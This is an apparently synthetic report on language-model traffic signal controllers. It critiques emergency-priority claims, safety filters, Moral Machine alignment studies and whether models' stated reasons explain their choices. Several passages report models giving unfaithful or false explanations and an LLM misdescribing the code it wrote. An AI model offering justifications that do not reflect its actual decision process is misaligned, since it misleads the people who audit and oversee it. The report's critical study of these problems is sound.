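Here w is the emergency vehicle's waiting time during the phase, in seconds. The second term is 5 if the vehicle doesn't wait, falls to 0 at five seconds, and then levels off, never going below −1. Raising an ambulance's wait from 10 seconds to 20 therefore lowers the reward by 0.26 points, the same amount as adding one car to a queue of 19. This is hard to reconcile with a prompt that puts emergency vehicles first.

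### Where the 83% comes from

Li and colleagues tested REG-TSC on simulated road networks with 17 junctions in Jinan, 19 in Hangzhou and 177 in Yizhuang, a district of Beijing. They report that it cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by 83.16% compared with other leading methods. This figure can be reproduced from their results by comparing REG-TSC with the average of all ten rival controllers, some of which did very badly. In the lighter Jinan traffic, one made emergency vehicles wait more than 17 minutes on average.

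The table shows average waiting times for emergency vehicles in seconds. LLMLight is the language-model controller that preceded Traffic-R1.

| Network and traffic | REG-TSC | LLMLight | Best rival | Average of ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, lighter | 12 | 112 | 103 (GPT-4o Mini) | 494 |
| Jinan, heavier | 55 | 81 | 81 (LLMLight) | 465 |
| Hangzhou, lighter | 29 | 184 | 81 (GPT-4o Mini) | 408 |
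| Hangzhou, heavier | 130 | 247 | 111 (GPT-4o Mini) | 482 |
| Yizhuang, lighter | 127 | 169 | 118 (PressLight) | 362 |
| Yizhuang, heavier | 132 | 374 | 224 (MPLight) | 743 |

The average cut compared with LLMLight alone is 57%. In two of the six tests, another controller did better than REG-TSC. The fairest measure of the emergency reasoning is to compare the system with and without it, which gives an average cut of about 34%.

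The added delay to other traffic looks small. The average wait for all vehicles was about 4% longer than with LLMLight in the lighter Jinan traffic and 3% longer in the heavier Hangzhou traffic, and it was shorter in the other four tests. But each test had only six emergency vehicles among at least 1,700 others, so even a long delay for nearby drivers would barely change the average.

With only six emergency vehicles, a single delay can also shift the average wait considerably. If one ambulance is stuck for an extra five minutes, the average rises by 50 seconds. Almost all the published averages are a whole number of seconds divided by six, which suggests that each comes from a single run. In the heavier Yizhuang traffic, adding the emergency reasoning cut the average wait for all 8,000 vehicles by 23%. Extra reasoning about six vehicles seems unlikely to have caused that, so something else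 probably differed between the runs. A further test with 20 emergency vehicles is more reassuring. In Jinan, their median journey took about 180 seconds with REG-TSC and 260 with GPT-4o Mini.

*VLMLight* (2025) describes a compromise in which a fast trained controller handles ordinary traffic and a language model takes over for emergencies. It reports that emergency vehicles wait up to 65% less than under controllers that use reinforcement learning alone, while performance in ordinary traffic drops by less than 1%. Neither this figure nor the 83% comes from a comparison with ordinary pre-emption, and a city would need that comparison before buying such a system.

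### A filter for unsafe actions

Separate code can check any recommendation from a language model before the lights change. Shi (2026) describes such a filter in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*. A predictive controller suggests an action, a language model accepts or changes it, and the filter checks the result against fixed limits: green must last 10 to 45 seconds, yellow must last exactly 3, and the signal must not skip a pedestrian who has asked to cross.

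If the language model's proposed action breaks a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action or the predictive controller's suggestion. Suppose a green light must last between 10 and 45 seconds. If the north–south light has been green for 25 seconds and the model proposes 30 more, the filter allows only 20. If the model proposes switching after 6 seconds of green, the filter delays the switch by 4 seconds. The system ignores any answer that isn't in the required format.

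The fallback has to pass the same checks, because Shi's predictive controller picks the phase with the highest expected demand and so could also skip a pedestrian. The manuscript reports no violations after filtering, but describes its results as illustrative figures to be replaced by real simulation output. The case for the filter therefore rests on its logic, which is sound but limited. A program can check 20 seconds against a limit of 45 every time without understanding the reason for either number.

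A filter is less suited to giving emergency vehicles priority. Shi's limits include a set of actions permitted when an emergency vehicle is present. If the rule is that an ambulance must get the next green, no action satisfies it when two ambulances approach on crossing roads.

### Two ambulances, a bus and a pedestrian

Suppose the north–south road has a green light. A pedestrian is halfway across the eastern arm of the junction, which is 80 feet wide, and east–west traffic can't start until she is clear. A bus with 50 passengers is waiting at the red light on the east–west road. One ambulance will arrive from the west in 6 seconds and another from the north in 10. Both ambulances have a clear lane. Assume they wait for a green light, although in many places they may pass a red one with care.

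At 3 feet per second, the pedestrian needs about 14 seconds to walk the remaining 40 feet. Changing the phase takes 5 seconds, which can overlap with her crossing. Every green must last at least 10 seconds. The table shows how long each vehicle would wait in this case and in a second case, where the northern ambulance is 25 seconds away.

| Northern ambulance arrives in | Who goes first | Northern ambulance waits (s) | Western ambulance waits (s) | Bus waits (s) |
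|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Northern | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 seconds | Western | 19 | 8 | 14 |
| 25 seconds | Northern | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| 25 seconds | Western | 4 | 8 | 14 |

If the northern ambulance is 10 seconds away, the safety limits practically decide which ambulance goes first, without anyone having to compare the patients. The western ambulance has to wait for the pedestrian anyway, so going second delays it by only one more second and saves the northern ambulance 19 seconds.

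If the northern ambulance is 25 seconds away, one of the two ambulances will be delayed. Letting the northern one go first saves it 4 seconds and delays the western one by 16. That is worth doing only if a second matters more than four times as much to the northern patient, which might be true if that patient is in cardiac arrest and the western patient has a broken wrist. No detector can measure how much a second matters to each patient.

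The published rules don't help much in choosing between two ambulances. The Delaware Administrative Code generally gives precedence to vehicles that are harder to control, which doesn't distinguish one ambulance from another. *LIDSA* (2026), a design for junctions without signals, clears the way for an emergency vehicle and makes conflicting traffic yield. Its formula covers one emergency approach, so applying it to each ambulance in turn would require both to go and both to yield. *Routing Emergency Vehicles in Arterial Road Networks using Real-time Mixed Criticality Systems* (2021) proposes giving emergency vehicles different levels of priority. This would work if the ambulance service assigned the levels, though a city would still have to decide whether a higher level always takes precedence or only carries more weight.

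The bus should have lower priority than both ambulances, as in most rankings of vehicle classes. A rule that counted only people would wrongly let the bus determine which patient went first, because in the 25-second case, sending the northern ambulance first delays the bus passengers by a total of 800 person-seconds, far more than the ambulances' own waits. In LIDSA, buses never interrupt other traffic, but being a bus can break a tie. Using the bus as a tiebreaker seems reasonable here too, provided the ambulances are equally urgent and would lose about the same amount of time.

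Even the pedestrian's protection reflects a policy choice. The 2009 federal wording, which Delaware's code follows, allowed pre-emption to shorten or skip pedestrian clearance, but never the yellow or the red clearance. Under that wording, the east–west light could have turned green after 5 seconds, while she still had 25 feet to go. The same edition did not let signal priority for a bus shorten her time. In 2013 the NCUTCD recommended that only trains, and boats at movable bridges, be able to shorten or skip pedestrian clearance. A US city today has to follow the 11th edition of the manual (Federal Highway Administration [FHWA], 2023), which took effect in January 2024.

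A filter could enforce whichever version a city must follow. The ambulance service and the city need to agree in advance on a rule for ordering the ambulances, because 6 seconds is too short to debate it. A language model could help by converting a dispatcher's notes into one of the agreed urgency levels, preferably before the ambulance sets off, when a person can still correct it. If the notes are unclear, the model should leave the level at its default and alert the dispatcher.

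### False and mistaken claims

All of these rankings depend on the claims being true. Wei and colleagues assume that incident reports are available from software that interprets camera images or from drivers and passengers using an app. A driver or passenger may name the wrong approach or lie to get home sooner, and the software may misclassify a parked van as a crash.

The verifier in Virtual Traffic Police wouldn't catch any of this, because it checks whether the settings fit the report but can't check whether the report is accurate. A false report of a blocked lane would lead it to approve a setting of 0 for a lane full of moving cars. The case would then enter the database with a favourable verdict and could influence later decisions.

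Claims can also become outdated. In the published algorithm, a setting stays in force until the language model changes it, so a lane might keep its 0 after the roadworks have gone. Conventional pre-emption handles this better. *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (2026) explains that a request begins when the vehicle reaches one detector and ends when it passes another or a time limit expires. Every change a language model makes to a setting should have a similar limit, after which the normal value returns unless someone renews the change.

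An authenticated request carries a digital signature from a device that the agency has registered, so the junction can confirm which device sent it and that nobody has altered it. This would keep an ordinary driver from posing as an ambulance. The signature can't show whether the ambulance has a patient on board, or whether its crew forgot to switch the device off on the way back to base. To check these things, the junction would have to compare the request with the dispatcher's record of active emergencies and with the vehicle's actual position and direction.

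Too much checking can also be dangerous. A real ambulance should still get a green light if the dispatcher's system is down. Wrongly refusing one could lead to a death, while granting one by mistake usually delays other drivers by less than a minute each. It therefore makes sense to accept an ambulance's authenticated request immediately, within the safety limits, and use a log to investigate suspicious requests afterwards. If the log showed repeated misuse, the agency could withdraw the device's registration.

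Reports from the public deserve less trust and can usually wait a little longer. One unconfirmed message about a crash could prompt staff to look at a camera. Several independent messages, or a sudden drop in the number of vehicles leaving the lane, might justify a small temporary change in the signal timing. But only the authenticated channel should be able to give a vehicle an ambulance's priority, however urgent a message sounds. Ordinary code should enforce this restriction, because an urgent message might lead a language model to grant that priority.

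## Moral Machine tests: whether models choose as people do

When neither the prompt nor a city's rules settle who goes first, a language model's choice depends on tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers can compare these tendencies with people's by using the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The game provides millions of human answers for comparison, but its scenarios differ from most traffic signal decisions, which are about who has to wait.

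### What the game measures

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the player must choose between two outcomes and cannot call them equal. For example, a self-driving car could carry straight on and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

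The scenarios vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: their species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The others are whether they are pedestrians or passengers, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve. Because the game mixes the factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over all the others:

effect = probability of sparing characters with one attribute − probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute

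The effect for age is 0.49, which means that players choosing between young and old people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. They also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

A single number can't show how much people disagree. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every player moderately favours the young, or that about half always spare the young and the other half choose at random.

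Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their average answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one that includes Latin America and France. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The players chose to take part, so they don't represent any country's population, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive.

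### Models, people and a coin toss

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models written versions of the scenarios. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 received 50,000 each, and GPT-4 answered 10,000. The preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people's, but GPT-4's were often stronger. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When asked why, it often replied that fewer people would die, although more people would die as a result of its choice.

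The follow-up, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. It combined the nine effects into one distance from the human averages:

distance = √Σ(model's effect − human effect)²

The table compares people with most models in the GPT-4o family on seven of the nine factors. The figures are rounded, and a negative number means the opposite preference.

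| Preference | People | GPT-4o family |
|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | over 0.5 |

A GPT-4 version from January 2024 was the closest model overall, with a distance of 0.6. Most of the GPT-4o family scored 0.9 to 1.0, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.2, and two small Gemma 2 models scored 2.0.

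Given the human figures, a model that chose at random would be at a distance of 1.1 to 1.2 from people, because its effect for every factor would be zero. Claude 3 Opus was no closer than that, and the typical proprietary model, at 0.9, was only about a quarter closer. This doesn't mean the models chose at random, because a model can also be far from people if it shows human preferences too strongly, as the GPT-4o family does with illegal crossing, or reverses them.

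Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human choices. The distance doubled from 0.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 1.6 for its successor, Llama 3.1. Size predicted the distance better than version did. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to human choices, and this difference was clearer among smaller models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

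The trend is a concern for signal control if roadside models have to be as small as Traffic-R1. In the 2025 study, the Llama model of about that size had a distance of 1.5, worse than a coin toss. Traffic-R1 has a different base model and extra training, so it might do better or worse.

### The same dilemma in other words

Some of the apparent agreement may come from how the scenarios were built. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examined Takemoto's 2024 method. In scenarios that tested group size, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group three times out of four, so a model that always picked Case 1 would have seemed to favour saving more lives. Both later studies describe following Takemoto's method, so the same flaw may affect the distances they report.

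Oh and Demberg then built a balanced set of scenarios and gave four models 16 versions of each prompt. The versions differed in ways that should not have affected the choice, such as the order of the two cases or whether they were labelled (A) and (B). Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.61% of scenarios, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.28%.

Requiring sixteen identical answers is strict, but the larger model often failed easier tests of consistency too. Swapping the order of the cases changed 19% of its answers, and swapping only their labels changed 37%. It was most consistent where human preferences are strong. On average, 16% of its answers changed when the two groups differed only in species, compared with 70% when they differed only in sex. A model with no preference between men and women would be expected to change its answer often, so some of this instability is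 harmless. But an engineer who tidies up a traffic signal's prompt could unintentionally change who goes first in a close case.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be steadier. In an example from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models all approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five. But agreement on an easy case is little evidence about hard ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate scarce organs, found that models can look aligned with people in clear cases and diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

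Changing the language may matter less than expected. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most did not align strongly with human preferences, but they did about as well in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. A model can still make different choices in two languages where it scores equally well, so a city would need to test the language its staff use.

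### Choosing in a story and acting

A model may answer questions about its values consistently and still make choices that don't match its answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated preferences of 24 models, taken from their answers, with their revealed preferences, inferred from their choices. The models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The study ranked the values by each set of preferences and correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

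The result depended on which answers were permitted. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which removed its weakest preferences. When models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices remained. A signal controller has to give some phase the green, so the most relevant test for signals allows "equal" or "depends" in the abstract questions but requires a choice in the dilemmas.

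Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely made the model's choices match its ranking and often made the mismatch worse. In earlier work they cite, alignment improved by about 23% with a list of three values but only 4% with a list of six. A city that writes a long list of priorities into a prompt can't assume the model will apply them.

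Even these dilemmas only describe actions, which the models never carry out. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then told them that they controlled the trolley and asked again. Both questions were about an imaginary trolley. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead made 20 models perform whichever task they chose. Because the tasks were things like sorting lists and answering questions, its method is more applicable to traffic than its findings are.

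Evidence beyond moral dilemmas also suggests that what a model says about itself is a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the ratings was 0.09. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour grows sharply once models act on their own, and that models that score well on judgment tests can still act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

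### Certain deaths and small delays

The larger problem is that the Moral Machine tests choices unlike the decisions involved in controlling a traffic signal. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) points out that classic moral dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic, while trade-offs between values are common. Players of the game choose which of two small groups is certain to die and which is certain to survive, whereas a signal spreads delay and slight risks over thousands of people.

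Suppose a longer crossing time delays 20,000 drivers by 4 seconds each per day, and spares each of 1,000 slow walkers a one-in-ten-million daily chance of serious injury. Together, the drivers lose about 22 hours a day, and the change prevents one serious injury every 27 years on average. Drivers therefore wait a combined 25 years for each injury prevented. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it. Moral Machine players slightly favour pedestrians over passengers in a fatal crash, but this doesn't help answer the question, because the game doesn't measure how much delay people would accept to avoid a small risk.

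The results may still be useful as a warning. The Moral Machine tests can't show whether the GPT-4o family's strong preference for people who cross legally would carry over to signal timing, but if it did, a controller might give too little protection to someone still in the road after the light has changed.

A decision that matches the average human answer can still be wrong. Players favoured the fit over the unfit and high-status people over low-status people, and few cities would want a traffic signal to do either. A German government commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' strong preference for the young. The GPT-4o family's weaker preference for the young is closer to the German rule, but it increases the models' measured distance from people.

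An average can also be a poor guide to a particular city. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that their average choices in its scenarios were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). But the people differed widely from one another, while the models were strikingly uniform. Chen and colleagues note that agencies in the United States also disagree about whether pre-emption for trains should take priority over pedestrians. A model that followed the majority view would set the wrong priority for the other agencies.

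### A test with signal conflicts

A better test would use conflicts that occur at traffic signals, such as a late bus against a queue of cars, or a slow pedestrian against traffic on a main road. For each conflict, it would list several lawful options, with the delay each would cause in seconds and, where possible, the risk. Residents, including people who don't drive, would rank the options and could mark two as equal.

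Models would then rank the same options many times, with the wording and the order of the options varied. Changes such as new labels should not affect the ranking, and a model is unreliable if they do. The ranking should respond to instructions such as putting safety first, because a model that ignores them is hard to govern. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which gave 14 models 27 trolley dilemmas under ten ethical framings, shows how to test the effect of such instructions.

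Finally, each model would control a simulated junction where the same conflicts arise. This step could follow *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), in which an agent must choose between two defensible actions with a single command and is scored mainly on whether it chooses consistently. Here, the command would set the next signal phase. Repeating each conflict with slightly different traffic would show how often the model picks each option, and the resulting ranking could be compared with the one it stated.

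One simple comparison counts pairs of options:

agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

These are invented results for three possible orders of service in the earlier conflict between the cars on approach A, the bus on approach B and the waiting pedestrians.

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | B, pedestrians, A | Pedestrians, B, A | B, A, pedestrians |
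| Model, when asked | B, pedestrians, A | Pedestrians, B, A | B, A, pedestrians |
| Model, in control | B, A, pedestrians | B, pedestrians, A | Pedestrians, B, A |

The model's stated ranking matches the residents' exactly, for a score of 1. Its actions keep only one of the three pairs in the residents' order, so they score (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33, a mismatch that a questionnaire alone would not have detected.

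The cause might be missing information rather than values. A model that ranks pedestrians highly when asked could still ignore them when controlling traffic if, like Traffic-R1, it normally receives only vehicle counts. Running the simulation twice, once with the controller's normal input and once with data on everyone at the junction, would show which explanation is right. If the problem is missing information, a city could fix it by adding a detector.

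The residents' answers need checking too, because people's choices in surveys differ from what they do. Someone who says on a form that they would accept a 60-second wait may cross on red after 40 seconds. Researchers could repeat some questions with people standing at the junction. They should also report how much residents agree, because a model can't be expected to match a shared view if residents don't have one.

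As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this test, or even its first half, in which people and language models rank the same signal conflicts. Developers already test their controllers on simulated junctions, so the test would not require a new kind of simulator. The residents' rankings are still missing, but a city could start collecting them before it chose a model.

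## ProcessLight: whether the stated reasons explain the decision

Developers often argue that a language model makes signal control more accountable because it explains each choice. *OracleTSC* argues that signal control needs transparent decisions to earn public trust, and that a language model can give reasons in plain words, while conventional reinforcement learning gives almost none. Traffic-R1 generates such a reason for every phase it picks.

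However, an explanation can fail because its facts are false or do not support the choice. It can also fail when the facts are true and support the choice but did not influence it, as when an official decides on a hunch and then asks an assistant to write up the reasons.

Traffic-R1's training scored the model's choice of signal phase but not its reasoning. Such training can reinforce reasoning that misstates a queue when the chosen phase is right. *ProcessLight*, a September 2026 paper from Tongji University in Shanghai, tries to fix this by scoring the reasoning as well.

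### Scoring each step

ProcessLight has the model reason in six steps, covering the available phases, local demand, space on the roads ahead, neighbouring junctions, recent trends and fairness. In each step, the model can make up to three claims, for example that six vehicles are queuing for the east–west left turn. It writes them in a fixed notation so that a program can compare each claim with the traffic data.

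To build the training data, the researchers simulated all four phases in each of 3,500 traffic situations and recorded the one that led to the best traffic, judged by measures such as average queue length. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then wrote reasoning that led to this phase. Like Traffic-R1, the controller is based on Qwen2.5-3B. It imitated 500 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers and then practised on the other 3,000 situations, writing eight answers to each.

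A step scores −1 if the data contradict any of its claims. Otherwise, its score is the share of DeepSeek's claims for the same step that it reproduces, so adding other true statements does not raise the score.

Some steps also matter more to the choice than others. To estimate a step's importance, the researchers delete it from an answer and measure how much the probabilities of the four phases change. They scale the results so that the importance of the six steps adds up to 1. The credit for a step is then:

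credit = w × outcome advantage + 0.3 × accuracy advantage

w = 0.4 + 3.6 × importance

Both advantages measure, in standard deviations, how the step compares with alternatives that follow the same earlier reasoning. The outcome advantage depends on how often the answers containing the step end in the right phase, and the accuracy advantage depends on the step's own score. Training makes the words in a step more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

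### A right choice with a wrong queue length

In a sample prompt from *ProcessLight*, the right choice is to give a green light to the vehicles turning left from the east–west road. Six are queuing, more than for any other phase, and they have had no green for five decisions.

Suppose the model writes four answers that agree on the first step. In the second step, two correctly put the queue at six vehicles and two put it at nine. The table shows the credit for the second step if it has average importance (w = 1).

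| Final choices | Stated queue | Credit from outcome | Credit from accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four right | 6 (true) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| All four right | 9 (false) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Only one wrong, in an answer with 6 | 6 (true) | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Only one wrong, in an answer with 6 | 9 (false) | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

The last two rows describe the same case, in which one of the answers with the true queue length ends in the wrong phase and the other three answers end in the right one.

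When all four choices are right, training on the outcome alone would treat the answers identically, while ProcessLight discourages the false figure. In the other case, the answers containing the false figure happened to choose better, so ProcessLight reinforces it. With the default settings, w never falls below 0.4, so an accuracy weight of 0.3 can't reverse the outcome when two alternatives are compared. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.4 lengthened journeys by about 2.5% on one Jinan recording.

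The researchers also inserted false claims and wrong choices into answers for 100 traffic situations. Scoring the outcome alone would have pushed 22% of the steps in the wrong direction, while adding the step scores would have pushed every step in the right direction. The judge in this test was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also written the reference answers.

### Results in simulation

The tests used the same five recordings from Jinan and Hangzhou as Traffic-R1's. The comparison included fixed-time control, max-pressure, eight reinforcement-learning controllers and several language models. In the published results for the reinforcement-learning controllers, the figures for two of the Jinan recordings appear to be swapped, so the table shows average journey times in seconds for the other three recordings.

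| Controller | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessLight | 284 | 315 | 407 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, same prompt | 285 | 322 | 412 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 286 | 329 | 408 |
| Traffic-R1 | 294 | 335 | 421 |
| Max-pressure | 298 | 344 | 439 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, same prompt, no training | 327 | 354 | 438 |

Journeys took 3% to 6% less time under ProcessLight than under Traffic-R1. Scoring the steps seems to have helped, since training on the outcome alone gave longer journeys on the first Hangzhou recording, at 334 seconds. But ProcessLight also receives data from neighbouring junctions, and LLMLight does not. Without those data, journeys under ProcessLight were shorter than under LLMLight on three recordings and longer on two.

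The narrowest leads are hard to trust because ProcessLight's average queue and average wait are inconsistent with each other. Both count the same stopped vehicles, so either can be calculated from the other. The two figures agree for all the conventional and reinforcement-learning controllers, but for ProcessLight they disagree on every recording, by 12% in one case.

There is less evidence about the reasoning itself. A graph in *ProcessLight* shows that its training method led to fewer false claims per answer than two standard methods, but the paper doesn't report what percentage of the finished model's claims were true. The program that checks claims against the traffic data was right about 97% of the time, again as judged by DeepSeek. If that rate applies to each claim separately, the program has roughly a 40% chance of misjudging at least one claim in an answer with 18.

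### True, relevant and decisive reasons

ProcessLight directly tests whether stated facts are true, but only facts written in the fixed notation. The published sample answer also includes a judgement in ordinary prose that congestion ahead is "still within manageable limits" for the left turn. The decision depends on that judgement, but no program checks it.

The test of whether the reasons support the action is weaker. The sample answer cites a short queue at the next junction to the west as a reason left-turning vehicles can move off. The figure is correct, but vehicles turning left from the east–west road leave to the north or south, so two of the three claims in that step concern roads these vehicles won't enter.

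Matching the smaller model's claims with DeepSeek's should discourage some irrelevant claims. But DeepSeek wrote its reasoning to fit a phase the simulator had already picked, so the smaller model learns to write justifications for known answers.

The deletion test comes closest to showing whether the stated reasons caused the action. In a check across five kinds of traffic, the most important step generally matched the factor that determined the best phase. This is encouraging, but ProcessLight calculates importance before the main training, to set the weights, and doesn't measure it for live decisions. A large effect from deleting a step would also be ambiguous, because a step that names the east–west left turn three times might make that phase more likely regardless of the facts it states.

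A sharper test would change only the queue length in the model's stated reasoning, say from six vehicles to zero, and check whether the model still picks the same phase. The model might still use the correct figure in the prompt, so a separate test should change that figure too.

### OracleTSC: rewarding agreement

In *OracleTSC*, from May 2026, the model writes eight answers about the same traffic during training. It earns a bonus if they agree on the phase, provided that the chosen phase shortens the queue by more than a set amount. *OracleTSC* doesn't score whether the explanations are true, so the eight answers could earn the full bonus even if their reasons contradicted one another.

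Training made the model a much better controller. At one simulated junction in Hangzhou, the average journey time fell from 595 seconds to 147, although the best conventional reinforcement-learning controller, which doesn't explain its decisions, achieved 104 seconds.

The explanations also became tidier. Before training, the model contradicted itself and confused the names of phases. In a sample from after training, it keeps the current phase green because four vehicles are approaching from a distance, although nobody is queuing for it. Many readers would find this explanation more convincing than the earlier ones, but it omits whether anyone is waiting on the other roads, so it lacks the comparison that any priority decision depends on.

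*OracleTSC* acknowledges that the model's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its choice. The paper describes faithful reasoning as an open research problem and leaves testing for it to future work. Contreras's study gives another reason for caution, because models' descriptions of themselves only weakly matched their behaviour.

### EvoSignal: a program that people can read

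A language model can instead write the priority rule in advance. In *EvoSignal* (October 2026), a language model revises a control program over 200 rounds, using simulation results as feedback. The best program then runs the signals without the language model. Zhejiang Dahua Technology, one of the institutions involved, also employs most of Chat2SPaT's developers.

On the five Jinan and Hangzhou recordings, the default program cut waiting by 17% to 49% compared with the best of 12 other controllers. On some recordings, up to four of the others produced shorter journeys. The program ran only once on each recording, and 11 of the 12 comparisons used results from an earlier benchmark.

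The whole priority rule fits on a page. One part gives a phase a bonus for going without a green:

bonus = 0.8 × (A − 4) × (1 + 0.2 × Q)

A is the number of decisions since the program last chose the phase, and Q is the number of vehicles waiting. The program makes one decision every 30 seconds. The bonus starts once A exceeds 4. The program adds the bonus to a demand score, then multiplies the total by 0.4 for the phase that is already green and by 0.95 for the others.

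An auditor can use this to work out how long a lone driver on a side street might wait. Suppose the main road has a steady demand score of 30 and the side street has a score of 2. While the main road is green, its priority is 0.4 × 30 = 12. The side street's priority first exceeds 12 when A reaches 16, eight minutes after its last green light. A city that limits waits to 90 seconds could reject the program before anyone had to wait eight minutes.

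The bonus also grows when Q is zero, so in the same traffic an apparently empty side street would get a green light after ten minutes. This usually wastes time, but it would help a cyclist the detector had missed.

The code has no terms for pedestrians, buses or emergency vehicles. One term responds to busy neighbouring junctions, but it subtracts the same amount from every phase, so it can't affect which phase is chosen.

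Auditors should read the code, because the language model's description of it may be wrong. According to the description of one revision recorded in *EvoSignal*, a green phase loses priority after six steps. But the code compares six with a timer in seconds, and at an ordinary decision the phase has already been green for at least 25 seconds, so it loses priority every time. The revision still improved all three traffic measures, so the simulation results wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

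Reading the code can't show whether 0.8 is the right number, which is partly a policy choice. It is also hard to predict how a rule will behave when 16 junctions affect one another, and the developers' tests don't isolate the effect of each rule in the final program. If a broken detector wrongly registers an empty road, the program can follow its rule correctly and still leave people waiting.

### What a decision log needs

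After a crash, investigators first need to know which lights were showing, and a model's explanation can't establish that. A useful log would timestamp the following records using one synchronised clock.

| Record | What investigators could find out |
|---|---|
| Colours displayed, as measured by the signal hardware | Whether conflicting movements had a green |
| Detector readings, button presses and equipment faults | Whether the system registered everyone involved |
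| Exact input, including messages from other junctions and stored values such as A | Whether the data were wrong before the decision |
| Versions of the model, prompt, program and settings | Which system to rerun |
| Full output, with stated reasons and the score or probability of each phase | Whether the stated facts were true and how close the choice was |
| Safety checks, fallbacks and the final command | Whether other software changed the decision |
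| Priority and pre-emption requests, with the sender | Whether a vehicle had a genuine claim |
| Staff approvals and overrides | Who intervened, and when |

The law may also require some of these records. The stated reasons belong in the log as part of the output, but investigators shouldn't treat them as proof of what caused the decision.

Rerunning the decision with one input changed at a time would give better evidence. If adding a car that the detector missed changes the phase, the missed detection probably contributed to the decision. If the phase stays the same, the priority rule is worth examining more closely.

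A fixed program should choose the same phase whenever its inputs and stored values are the same. But junctions in EvoSignal update one after another, so the data they share may come from different moments. The log therefore has to record what each junction had received when it chose. A language model may choose differently each time, even with identical input, so investigators would have to rerun it many times and report how often it made the choice that preceded the crash.

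## Human review and override: Caltrans, Shanghai and the San Francisco blackout

A decision log helps investigators after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, a person has to review a bad decision before it takes effect or override it afterwards, which means stopping, replacing or reversing it in time to matter. The faster decisions are made, the less time people have to do either. Engineers at Caltrans, California's transport department, can wait a week before reviewing an AI-written draft, while the traffic police in Shanghai run a model that can change the lights within seconds.

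### Caltrans: drafts that can wait

*From Hours to Minutes*, an award page from NASCIO, the association of US state technology chiefs, describes two generative AI platforms that Caltrans uses to advise staff. Traffic Mobility Insights, which Caltrans launched in August 2025, combines seven statewide traffic systems with nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents, and engineers can question it in plain English. Road Safety Insights, which followed in November, uses more than 30 datasets to find places where pedestrians and cyclists are at high risk.

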